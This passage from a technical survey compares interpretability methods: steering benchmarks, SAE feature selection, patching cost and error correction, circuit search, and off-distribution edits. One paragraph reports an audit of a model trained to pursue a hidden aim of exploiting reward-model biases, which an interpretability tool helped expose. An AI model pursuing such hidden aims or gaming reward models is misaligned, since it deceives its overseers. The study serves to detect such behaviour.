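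The test may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. The automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. For the smaller model, they had to use SAEs trained on Gemma before it was tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4o mini also both wrote the training replies and judged the results, which may favour methods that learn to imitate those replies. The form of the edit is less likely to explain the SAEs' low scores, because clamping, the method Anthropic used on Sonnet, averaged only 0.088.

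The judge also makes mistakes. When a feature labelled "cavalry" was turned up, the model responded to an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by writing about a hungry horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Jørgensen and Hansen found that Danish students were more generous than GPT-4o mini on some ratings, but found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. The scores may therefore be somewhat too low even if the ranking of methods is right.

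### Concepts that a method has not seen

Most of the methods in the table need training examples for each concept. HyperSteer, which turns a written description into a steering vector, can also produce vectors for concepts absent from its training. Sun and colleagues tested it at layer 20 on 500 concepts from its training and 500 that were absent. The table shows the version that also takes the steered model's activations as input.

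| Model and method | Concepts seen in training | Concepts not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HyperSteer | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompting | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts it was trained on. It scores about 0.15 lower than prompting on new concepts, but still much higher than ReFT-r1 scores on its own training concepts. Even the simplest version of HyperSteer, which ignores the user's prompt, scored 0.633 on new concepts in the larger model, about the same as ReFT-r1's 0.630.

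This is the best evidence on AxBench that a method can steer reliably without searching for components. The method needs a lot of training data, since scores on new concepts rose by only a roughly constant amount each time the number of training descriptions grew by the same factor. The new concepts came from SAE labels, so a request such as "friendly but never jokes" would be a harder test.

### A rebuttal on behalf of SAEs

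Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had underrated SAEs because its labels were poor. As labels, they instead used Stack Exchange tags from 11 forums on subjects ranging from cooking to law. They treated each feature as a detector that predicted a tag for a post if the feature was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens.

A common measure of how well a feature matches a tag is the F1 score, which is high when a detector finds most of the right posts and few wrong ones. But F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for rare and frequent tags are not comparable. The calibrated version corrects for this:

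$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the detector correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number where it predicts the tag wrongly, and $FN$ the number where it misses the tag. $\pi$ is the tag's real share of posts, and $\pi_0$ is a hypothetical share that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001 for every tag.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature picks out 80 of them along with 20 untagged posts. Ordinary F1 is 160/(160 + 20 + 20) = 0.8. In the calibrated score, each of the untagged posts counts about ten times, so the score is 160/(160 + 202 + 20), or about 0.42. This strict setting favours features that are active throughout posts about baseball and rarely active elsewhere.

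The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original SAE results. The researchers had developed the method on layer 32 only, so the improvement at layer 17 is a useful check on whether it works at other layers.

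Prompting still scored higher overall. Feature steering scored almost as high on the concept rating alone, so most of the gap came from lower ratings for fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage". They also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

### Who chooses the concepts

The rebuttal differs from the original test in its tuning as well as its labels. Jørgensen and Hansen set the steering strength separately for each pair of feature and tag. Wu and colleagues state that they also chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features. The rebuttal tuned more thoroughly, with 20 instructions and 20 strengths per pair. The extra tuning probably explains little of the gain, because 100 random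 features with their standard labels scored about as poorly in the new set-up as in the old one.

The choice of concepts matters more. AxBench fixes its list in advance and scores every concept on it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the features and tags for the best-matching pairs and tested only those. A user who wants more formal letters starts with the concept, so the new method would help only if formality happened to have a well-matched feature.

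Other results suggest that this freedom accounts for much of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues picked the best detector for each concept on a fixed list, steering did not improve. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the standard labels to their selected features, those features still steered better than random ones, so they were easier to steer with even without the new labels. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's labels, perhaps because "baseball" makes a clearer prompt than a long, automatically generated description.

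*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also indicates how much the list matters. It applied AxBench's scoring rule to the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. Steering with the average difference between paired examples scored 0.752 on the level "Understand", about three times the average score for difference of means in AxBench. On "Remember", which requires the model to stop elaborating, every method scored below 0.51. The two studies may differ in other ways, but a score from one list clearly does not measure a method's general reliability.

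The rebuttal therefore shows that some SAE features steer well and do what their labels suggest, but not whether a dictionary has a working feature for most of the concepts users ask for. The researchers could test this by fixing the list of tags before the search and scoring every tag, counting a failure wherever no feature fits.

### Do clearer features steer better?

If good labels help, dictionaries whose features are easier to describe should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs, trained on three models using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from example passages and then predict which other passages would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring rule.

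They compared the two rankings of the SAEs with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Without ties, tau is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. In roughly 65% of pairs, then, the more interpretable SAE was also the better one for steering, compared with the 50% one would expect by chance.

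Differences in sparsity may explain part of even this weak link. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, tau was 0.54, but among those with about 520 it was −0.22. When the researchers compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average was 0.17, and its interval included zero. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether the more clearly labelled of two features in the same dictionary is the better choice.

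Wang and colleagues propose choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. They turn one feature up and compute

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\text{after}} + \log p_{\text{before}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the most likely token. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, $\Delta C$ is about 0.69. They keep features with large changes in either direction, on the reasoning that a feature with almost no effect on the output cannot steer it.

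| Features | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an improvement of 52.52% over the output score, the earlier method of Arad and colleagues. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. Comparing the scores in the table directly gives improvements of about 41%, 37% and 13%. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which probably inflates the new rule's scores. As with Jørgensen and Hansen's results, higher scores for selected features don't help a user whose concept has no such feature.

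After this selection, tau fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This need not conflict with the rebuttal, in which features that closely matched a human tag also steered well, because a feature can be easy to describe and still have little to do with a useful concept. For example, a language model could learn to predict a feature that responds to the letters "coff", but that feature would not match the tag "coffee" nearly as well.

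### Small changes that break the effect

That example comes from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), which repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs for all 32 layers. The basic effect was easy to reproduce. At strength 2, a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and at strength −2 it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

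Other features were less predictable. The one that gave the study its title is in layer 29 and is labelled "references to coffee". It is also active on "coffin", and when the researchers turned it far down, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead. Two features in other layers have the same label, but all three respond to different words and affect the output differently. A user who searched for "coffee" could not tell from the labels which one to choose.

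The effect of a feature also depended on the steering strength in ways that were not clear from its label. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With the only tennis feature in layer 16 at strength 1, it answered soccer, and at strength 2 it mentioned tennis. Features for sadness and for lists needed strengths of 10 or 15 in some of the tests. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering in late layers often had very little effect.

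Ronge and colleagues describe these examples as a caution against generalising, not as a survey, and they don't give a failure rate. The examples show that one feature can steer convincingly while another in the same dictionary fails. Some of the fragility may be specific to these SAEs, which come from the same collection that Jørgensen and Hansen could not get to work. Still, the examples help explain AxBench's low averages. If the useful steering strength differs from feature to feature and some labels are wrong, many attempts will fail even when the dictionary contains a feature that would have worked.

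### What to hold equal

A fair comparison of interventions has to hold their strength equal, but researchers can do this in several ways, and the choice can change the outcome. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* by comparing two ways of patching the same sparse autoencoder features.

An SAE's encoder assigns each feature a value, but other sets of values can reconstruct the activation at least as well. The researchers took one set from the encoder and another from a least-squares fit. With each set, they patched a group of features for singular and plural from one sentence into another, to see whether the model would switch from "is" to "are" or the reverse. They then rescaled the second patch to match the strength of the first in one of three respects:

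1. The total length of the patch over all token positions.
2. The length of the patch at each position separately.
3. The change in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_j p_j \log (p_j / q_j)$, where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities of token $j$ before and after the patch.

On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's patch switched the answer 175 times. When the two patches had the same total length, the second patch failed to switch 11 of those answers and switched one that the encoder's patch had not. When the two patches changed the probabilities by the same amount, their results agreed every time. Researchers using the same model, features and sentences could therefore conclude either that the second set of values is less reliable or that the two sets are equivalent, depending on which quantity they held equal.

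Matching the length at each position is sometimes a better choice than matching the output. On 24 inputs where Gemma 2 2B had to choose between "himself" and "herself", the effects of the two patches differed by an average of 0.047 logits when the change in probabilities was held equal, and by only 0.012 when the length at each position was held equal, though so few inputs give only a rough indication. Matching the output is also somewhat circular, because the probabilities include those of the two answers under test. When the researchers left those two answers out of the calculation on the Llama inputs, the second patch no longer produced two of the switches, so most of the agreement did not depend on including them.

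Zhang and colleagues studied a choice between two words rather than open-ended steering, but rankings of steering methods have the same problem. Suppose one vector makes 60% of a model's letters formal and another of equal length makes 40% formal, but the first disturbs the model's choice of words twice as much. If a researcher scaled both to cause the same disturbance, the second might make more letters formal. AxBench avoids the issue by using the strength at which each method scores best. That is reasonable for a user who wants the best result, but it doesn't show which direction has the larger effect for a given amount of change.

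### Why these scores cannot rank patching

AxBench does not include activation patching, and adding it would make little sense. The benchmark supplies a concept and an unrelated instruction, whereas patching needs two matched prompts and an activation to copy between them. Researchers use patching to support a claim that a certain component carries the difference between the prompts. A patch could recover the whole logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" without giving anyone a way to make a model write about Paris. Similarly, someone could find a steering vector that gets the top score on every reply and still not know which heads are involved. Patching has its own reliability problems, such as results that change with the corruption method, but rating the model's replies would not detect them.

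Researchers can compare edits to components with other kinds of steering. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) adapts its method to AxBench by computing the average difference between positive and negative examples at every attention head, then refining the edit to make the positive examples more probable. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares inference-time intervention, which edits attention heads chosen by probes, with prompting, SAE steering and several kinds of steering vector. Neither method chooses its heads by patching, so a good score would be evidence for editing heads, but not that patching finds the right ones.

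A common test would need concepts that suit both approaches. Formality is one, because for patching researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in formality, and for steering they can write descriptions or example letters. They would fix the list of concepts in advance, draw it from several sources besides SAE labels, and count it as a failure when a method has no feature or component for a concept. Every method would get the same examples and the same number of attempts to find a good strength. The researchers would report results at each method's best strength and at an equal change in the output, for several model families.

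Steering evaluations should report more than an average score. A method that averages 0.5 could work every time on half of the concepts or half the time on all of them. Reporting the share of concepts for which at least 80% of replies score above zero would distinguish these cases, although measuring it well would take more than AxBench's five test instructions per concept. Scores for steered replies also can't show whether the located heads produce the behaviour when the model isn't steered, which needs a separate experiment. If patching has identified certain heads as the source of formality, removing them should make the model's unsteered letters less formal.

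## What each method costs as models grow

Removing the attention heads that make a model's letters formal takes one run of the model per letter, but finding those heads first takes far more runs, and the number grows with the model. Steering avoids this search but requires a trained dictionary or converter, so it may not reduce the total work.

### The cost of an exhaustive search

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons, so patching each component once takes 1,024 runs for the heads and 458,752 for the neurons. To learn where in the sentence a component matters, a researcher also has to patch each token position separately, and a stable average takes many pairs of prompts.

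| Search | Runs for all heads | Runs for all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of prompts, all positions together | 1,024 | 458,752 |
| One pair, 15 positions separately | 15,360 | 6,881,280 |
| 100 pairs, 15 positions separately | 1,536,000 | 688,128,000 |

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched every attention head of Llama 3.1 8B without separating token positions, which took 97 minutes on the slowest of their tasks. At the same rate, patching every neuron would take about 30 days. Larger models have more components, and each run takes longer. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on one prompt of 1,024 tokens in *AtP*.

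### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with an estimate. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves all the activations. One backward pass then gives the gradient of the output score $M$ with respect to every activation, that is, how fast the score would change if that activation changed slightly. If a component's activation is $a$ in the run to be patched and $a'$ in the other run, the estimated effect of the patch is

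$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has. For 100 pairs, that is 300 passes instead of the 688 million runs in the table.

The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how well the query matches the key. The logit difference is 4 times that weight. In the original run, $s$ is 6 and the weight is 0.998. A patch lowers $s$ to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the logit difference falls by 1.99. But the attention weight is saturated at $s = 6$, where the curve's slope is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is 4 × 0.0025 × (−6) = −0.06. Attribution patching would therefore miss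 a component with a large effect.

Kramár and colleagues worry more about missed components than about false alarms, because researchers normally patch the top-ranked components exactly, which exposes false alarms, but don't check the ones at the bottom of the list.

### Correcting the estimates

Several methods try to correct these errors. Applied to the invented example, they give very different answers.

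| Method | Estimated change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −1.99 |
| Attribution patching | −0.06 |
| AtP\* | −1.99 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −1.99 |
| Second-order correction, one step | −0.24 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | −1.95 |
| RelP | 0 |

AtP\*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. AtP\* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2, but if the gradient estimates the reduction as 0.98, the estimated effect is only 0.02. To counter this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each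 time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and countries, recomputing attention removed most of the false negatives among attention components. Cancellation tended to depend on the prompt, so the repeated backward passes helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts.

Integrated gradients works well in the example, but its repeated backward passes can take a lot of compute. Arora and colleagues used only ten passes for their neuron circuits, whereas Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the compute at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. The difference is probably so large because the slower version follows a separate path for each component.

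Zhang and Wang also looked for the source of the errors. They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their correction therefore adds the curvature of the whole remaining network:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score. One correction costs about three times as much as a backward pass. For large changes, they split the patch into steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning. In the example this ratio is about 3, and anything near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

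RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared both with exact patching in *RelP*, using 100 pairs of sentences about indirect objects. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but they could still all be too large or too small. RelP gives 0 in the example because it freezes the attention weights, so it should underestimate the effects of components that redirect attention, such as the four heads that direct the name movers in GPT-2 small. Consistent with this, the improvements were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

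A few exact patches can also show how wrong the other estimates are. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small, varied sample of neurons exactly, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they have not checked. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.03 too low, they raise every other estimate by 0.03. They use the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

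With 256 exact patches per layer, the correction lowered the average error by 17–26% on Gemma 2 9B and by 14–18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. Without the correction, the number of checks a researcher needs depends heavily on the behaviour. To reduce the error in a Gemma layer of 14,336 neurons to 1% of the total effect, Zhang and colleagues had to check 32 neurons for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual recall. A researcher studying a new behaviour won't know in advance which of these cases it resembles.

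### Automated circuit search

A ranking of components doesn't show how they connect. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections. It replaces each connection's value with the one from the corrupted run, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. ACDC has to test connections one by one, and our example model has 507,904 pairs of an earlier and a later head, or about 1.5 million connections if we count the later head's query, key and value separately. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids these individual tests by using gradients to score every connection, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. A variant, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients.

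Errors in the estimates affect both versions, and even exact scores are misleading when heads compensate for one another. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.14, while patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. A search that ranks heads by these scores would put the backups above the name movers, which normally perform the task.

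The paper's own method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads. It draws many sets, measures how much damage patching each one does, and makes the heads in the most damaging sets more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only together, and then shrink. Some versions also hold later heads at their original values so they can't compensate for the patched ones. The table shows averages over three models and five tasks, with extra weight on small circuits. Higher is better in every column.

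| Search method | Damage to the task when the circuit is patched | Faithfulness | Damage to the task minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner barely improves on exact patching here, so its main advantage is speed. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching, but it was slower on the two smaller models. The 14–16 minutes exclude the experiments that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used to choose its settings. EAP-IG did worse than plain EAP, most clearly in the last column, because its top heads tended to be the same for different tasks. Removing such a circuit to disable one ability would therefore damage others.

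Some search methods need less computation, but the evidence for their accuracy comes from easier cases. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests its method, CircuitLasso, on 16 synthetic tasks and the indirect-object task, using transformers whose true circuits are known. CircuitLasso matched the accuracy of EAP and EAP-IG with a fraction of the computation. The true circuits in commercial models are unknown, so search results there can't be checked in the same way.

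Most of these searches also take up researchers' time, because they need matched prompts. Arora and colleagues found that they could drop this requirement for neurons by comparing each activation with zero instead of its value on a second prompt, and their main findings still held.

### What the alternatives cost before the first edit

SAEs are themselves large networks, and each model needs its own set. An SAE with 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, has about 1.07 billion weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. One SAE for each of the 32 layers would bring the total to 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as Llama itself. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training just one of them on a billion tokens would take about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, not counting the runs of Llama that supply the activations.

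Labelling the features takes additional computation. If a language model reads 20 passages of 100 tokens for each feature, it has to read about 8.4 billion tokens to label all 32 dictionaries. Researchers can avoid most of this work by labelling only the features that respond to examples of the concept they want.

Most of the work of locating features goes into training the dictionaries, and searching them afterwards takes little compute. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses 500 contrasting examples to find connected features in neighbouring layers, then steers the model with them. On Gemma 2 2B, the search took about 38 seconds on one A100 data-centre GPU, roughly as long as computing an ordinary steering vector from the same examples.

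HyperSteer's largest expense may be its examples. A language model has to write about 1.15 million of them, 72 for each of the 16,000 training descriptions. Training runs on a single A100, although the network that writes vectors for Gemma 2 2B has almost as many parameters as Gemma itself. Sun and colleagues measured how much computation it needs to match ReFT-r1, which learns each vector separately at a cost of about 666 trillion operations. For a training set of $c$ concepts, they fitted HyperSteer's cost per concept, in trillions of operations, as

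$$F(c) = 88 + 1521\,e^{-0.0034c}.$$

With ten concepts, HyperSteer's training compute is about 1,560 per concept, more than twice ReFT-r1's. The two methods use the same amount per concept at about 280 concepts, and HyperSteer's falls to about 88 with thousands of concepts. These figures are based on performance on ten concepts from the training set, so they don't show how much training a new description requires.

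NLAs take more compute, because training one involves two full language models. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100s (a newer GPU), or 24 GPU-days, to produce an NLA for one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction improves with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. They also saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, which would spread the compute over several models, but did not study it carefully.

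Once trained, an NLA takes much more compute to read a full transcript than to steer a model. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, while an edit needs only a few descriptions.

### One large cost or many small ones

Locating components takes more computation for every new task, while a dictionary or converter takes one large computation that serves all later uses. At 97 minutes per task, exact patching would take almost three years to find the heads for all 16,000 of HyperSteer's concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, and JuntaLearner would take more than five months.

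With attribution patching, computation doesn't rule out locating components for thousands of concepts. At 100 pairs of prompts per concept, it would take 3.2 million forward passes and 1.6 million backward passes. HyperSteer goes through its 1.15 million examples three times, for a total of 3.5 million steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through both the steered model and the hypernetwork. The harder parts of locating components are writing 1.6 million pairs of matched prompts and checking which estimates to trust. The researcher would then still need an edit for each set of heads.

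### Coverage

A larger budget does not guarantee that a method covers the concept someone needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a hidden aim. It exploited supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but none for the idea that they were biases of a reward model. The output of an NLA trained on general text often included that idea, and AI agents that used the NLA could find the hidden aim without seeing the training data. The NLA had some advantage in this comparison because it began as a copy of the altered model and so already contained the relevant knowledge. The output of an NLA for a later layer did not mention reward models.

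Systems that steer from a description accept any request, so their gaps are harder to notice. Users can see when a feature is missing, but HyperSteer returns a vector for every description, including those on which it fails. Users therefore have to test the vector for every new concept.

A circuit usually covers one task on one family of prompts, but it isn't obvious which prompts belong to that family. The heads that Li and colleagues found for one order of letters often failed on another order. But disabling the same heads still removed 64–93% of the effect when only the wording of the final cue changed. The heads also worked for letter counts that weren't used to select them. Researchers can therefore reuse some circuits, but they have to test each kind of change separately.

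### The largest models so far

| Method | Largest model | What researchers did there |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of heads | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Traced how it answers multiple-choice questions |
| Corrected attribution patching | Qwen3-32B | Estimated the effect of every neuron in three layers |
| JuntaLearner | Llama 3.1 8B | Ranked all attention heads on five tasks |
| SAE steering | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Steered with features from one layer |
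| HyperSteer | Gemma 2 9B | Steered towards 1,000 concepts |
| NLA steering | Claude Opus 4.6, size undisclosed | Made two kinds of edit at one layer |

Lieberum and colleagues had already located attention heads in a large model, Chinchilla, in 2023, but they did so for only one kind of question and did not locate neurons. The steering results on Claude come from Anthropic, which has access to its own models and the hardware to train NLAs for them. The differences in the table may therefore reflect who did the research as much as what each method can handle.

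Attribution patching needs only gradients, so a company could run it on its largest models today. Checking the estimates would be harder. Zhang and colleagues measured the error of theirs by comparing them with exact effects, but calculating exact effects for every neuron in a much larger model would take too much compute. Researchers would instead have to patch a random sample of the low-ranked components and infer how large an effect they might have missed. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical test of this kind, which patches random groups of these components together. It assumes that the effects within a group roughly add up, which is false when one head compensates for another.

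## Are edited activations states the model could reach by itself?

Patching and steering can both create off-distribution activations, which no ordinary input would produce. The output may then reflect the edit rather than the way the model normally works.

### How real values combine into an unreal activation

Grant and colleagues explain this with a circle. Suppose a model's natural activations for one class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). One input gives (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (5, 5), which is about 7.07 from the centre and so well outside the circle. For a circle of radius $r$, the distance is

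$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

Some patches stay inside. For example, combining (3, 4) and (4, 3) in the same way gives (3, 3), which is 4.24 from the centre. But if the natural activations form a region without gaps or dents, some patch will leave it unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. Real activations are unlikely to be this independent, because related concepts tend to occur together.

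The proof also covers patching a whole attention head, if we treat all the heads' outputs as one long vector. After the patch, one head's output fits the Eiffel Tower while the others still fit the Colosseum, and perhaps no prompt produces that combination.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions, and SAE reconstruction on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace to patch, on a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one would have to move the edited activations to match a natural set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural sets.

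The SAE result applies to only some kinds of steering. The researchers replaced each activation with its reconstruction without also turning a feature up, so they measured only the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues avoid this error by adding it back to the reconstruction.

### When the difference matters

An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates, changing (1, 2) to (4, −1) has no effect on it. More generally, adding $v$ to an activation $h$ does not affect a layer with weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h + v) = Wh$. If later layers use only the sign of a number, raising it from 2 to 9 does not affect their output, even if 9 never occurs naturally alongside the other values.

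Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not, or if it changes behaviour in situations the researcher has not tested. They illustrate this with a small network that sums the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. They add the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
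|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit makes the network classify both inputs as class A, as intended. But for the first input, it does this by activating unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who checked only the classifications would wrongly take both results as evidence of how the network recognises class A.

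The same edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and a number representing context. The network kept the edited input in class A when that number was below 0.75, but switched it to class C when the number was between 0.75 and 1. Context values in that range never cause this switch with natural activations. Researchers can test an edit in many contexts, but not in all of them.

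Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines an explanation of how the model writes formal letters, but it may not matter to a user who only wants a formal letter.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patched activation $\hat h$ is supposed to have. They then train DAS with a penalty for differing from this average, $h_{CL}$:

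$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

Giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence in the 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspaces worked better on classes left out of training.

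The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, so it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. An average can also be a poor target. In the small network above, the average of the two natural class A activations gives a total of 0, so the network would not assign that average to class A.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described one way in which a patch can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't use. Their example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and it computes

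$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could have a large effect but is always zero. Unit 3 varies with the input and affects the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in values from a run on the input 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
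|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the projection onto the patched direction is 3.54 in the run on 5 and 0.71 in the run on 1. The patch adds the difference, 2.83, along that direction, which raises units 1 and 2 by 2 each. This difference in projection comes entirely from unit 1, but the patch affects the output entirely through unit 2. Judged by its output, the patch works as well as patching unit 3, even though the network never uses unit 2.

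Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find directions that encode which of the two names comes first in the indirect-object sentences, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation does not use. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights cancel, and for the residual stream, the part that the name mover heads do not read. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

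| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that DAS was not finding something the MLP had learned.

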